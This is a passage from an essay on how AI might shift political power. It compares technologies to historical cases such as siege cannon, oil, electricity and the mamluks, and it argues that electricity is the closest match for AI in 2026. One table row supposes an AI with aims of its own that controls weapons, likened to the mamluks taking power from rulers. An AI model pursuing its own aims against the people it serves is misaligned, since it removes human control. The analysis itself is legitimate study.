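| Stays too expensive for all but a few owners | Siege cannon | Smaller powers lose their independence |
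| Earns most of a country's income | Oil | Much depends on the institutions the country already has |
| Is cheap, and hard to defend against | Muskets and small drones | Rebels gain, at least until governments find a defence |
| Must act faster than people can consult | Nuclear weapons | One person, or a machine, makes the decision |
| Can watch and strike but not win cooperation | Aircraft | Rulers can punish people more easily than govern them |
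| Needs new skills and organisations before it is much use | Electricity | Change takes decades, and states with many engineers gain most |
| Has aims of its own and controls weapons | The mamluks | Rulers lose power along with their subjects |

Several of these could be true at once. An AI that only a few companies could afford to build might still be cheap to use, so it could strengthen both those companies and small groups of rebels.

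In 2026 electricity is the closest match for most uses of AI, because organisations are still learning how to use it and need people to check its work. The people who make advanced chips and run the largest data centres are, like miners, few and hard to replace, but they are well paid, work for rival companies in several countries and have seldom acted together. Oil will become a closer match if governments start to draw most of their revenue from AI companies while employment falls.
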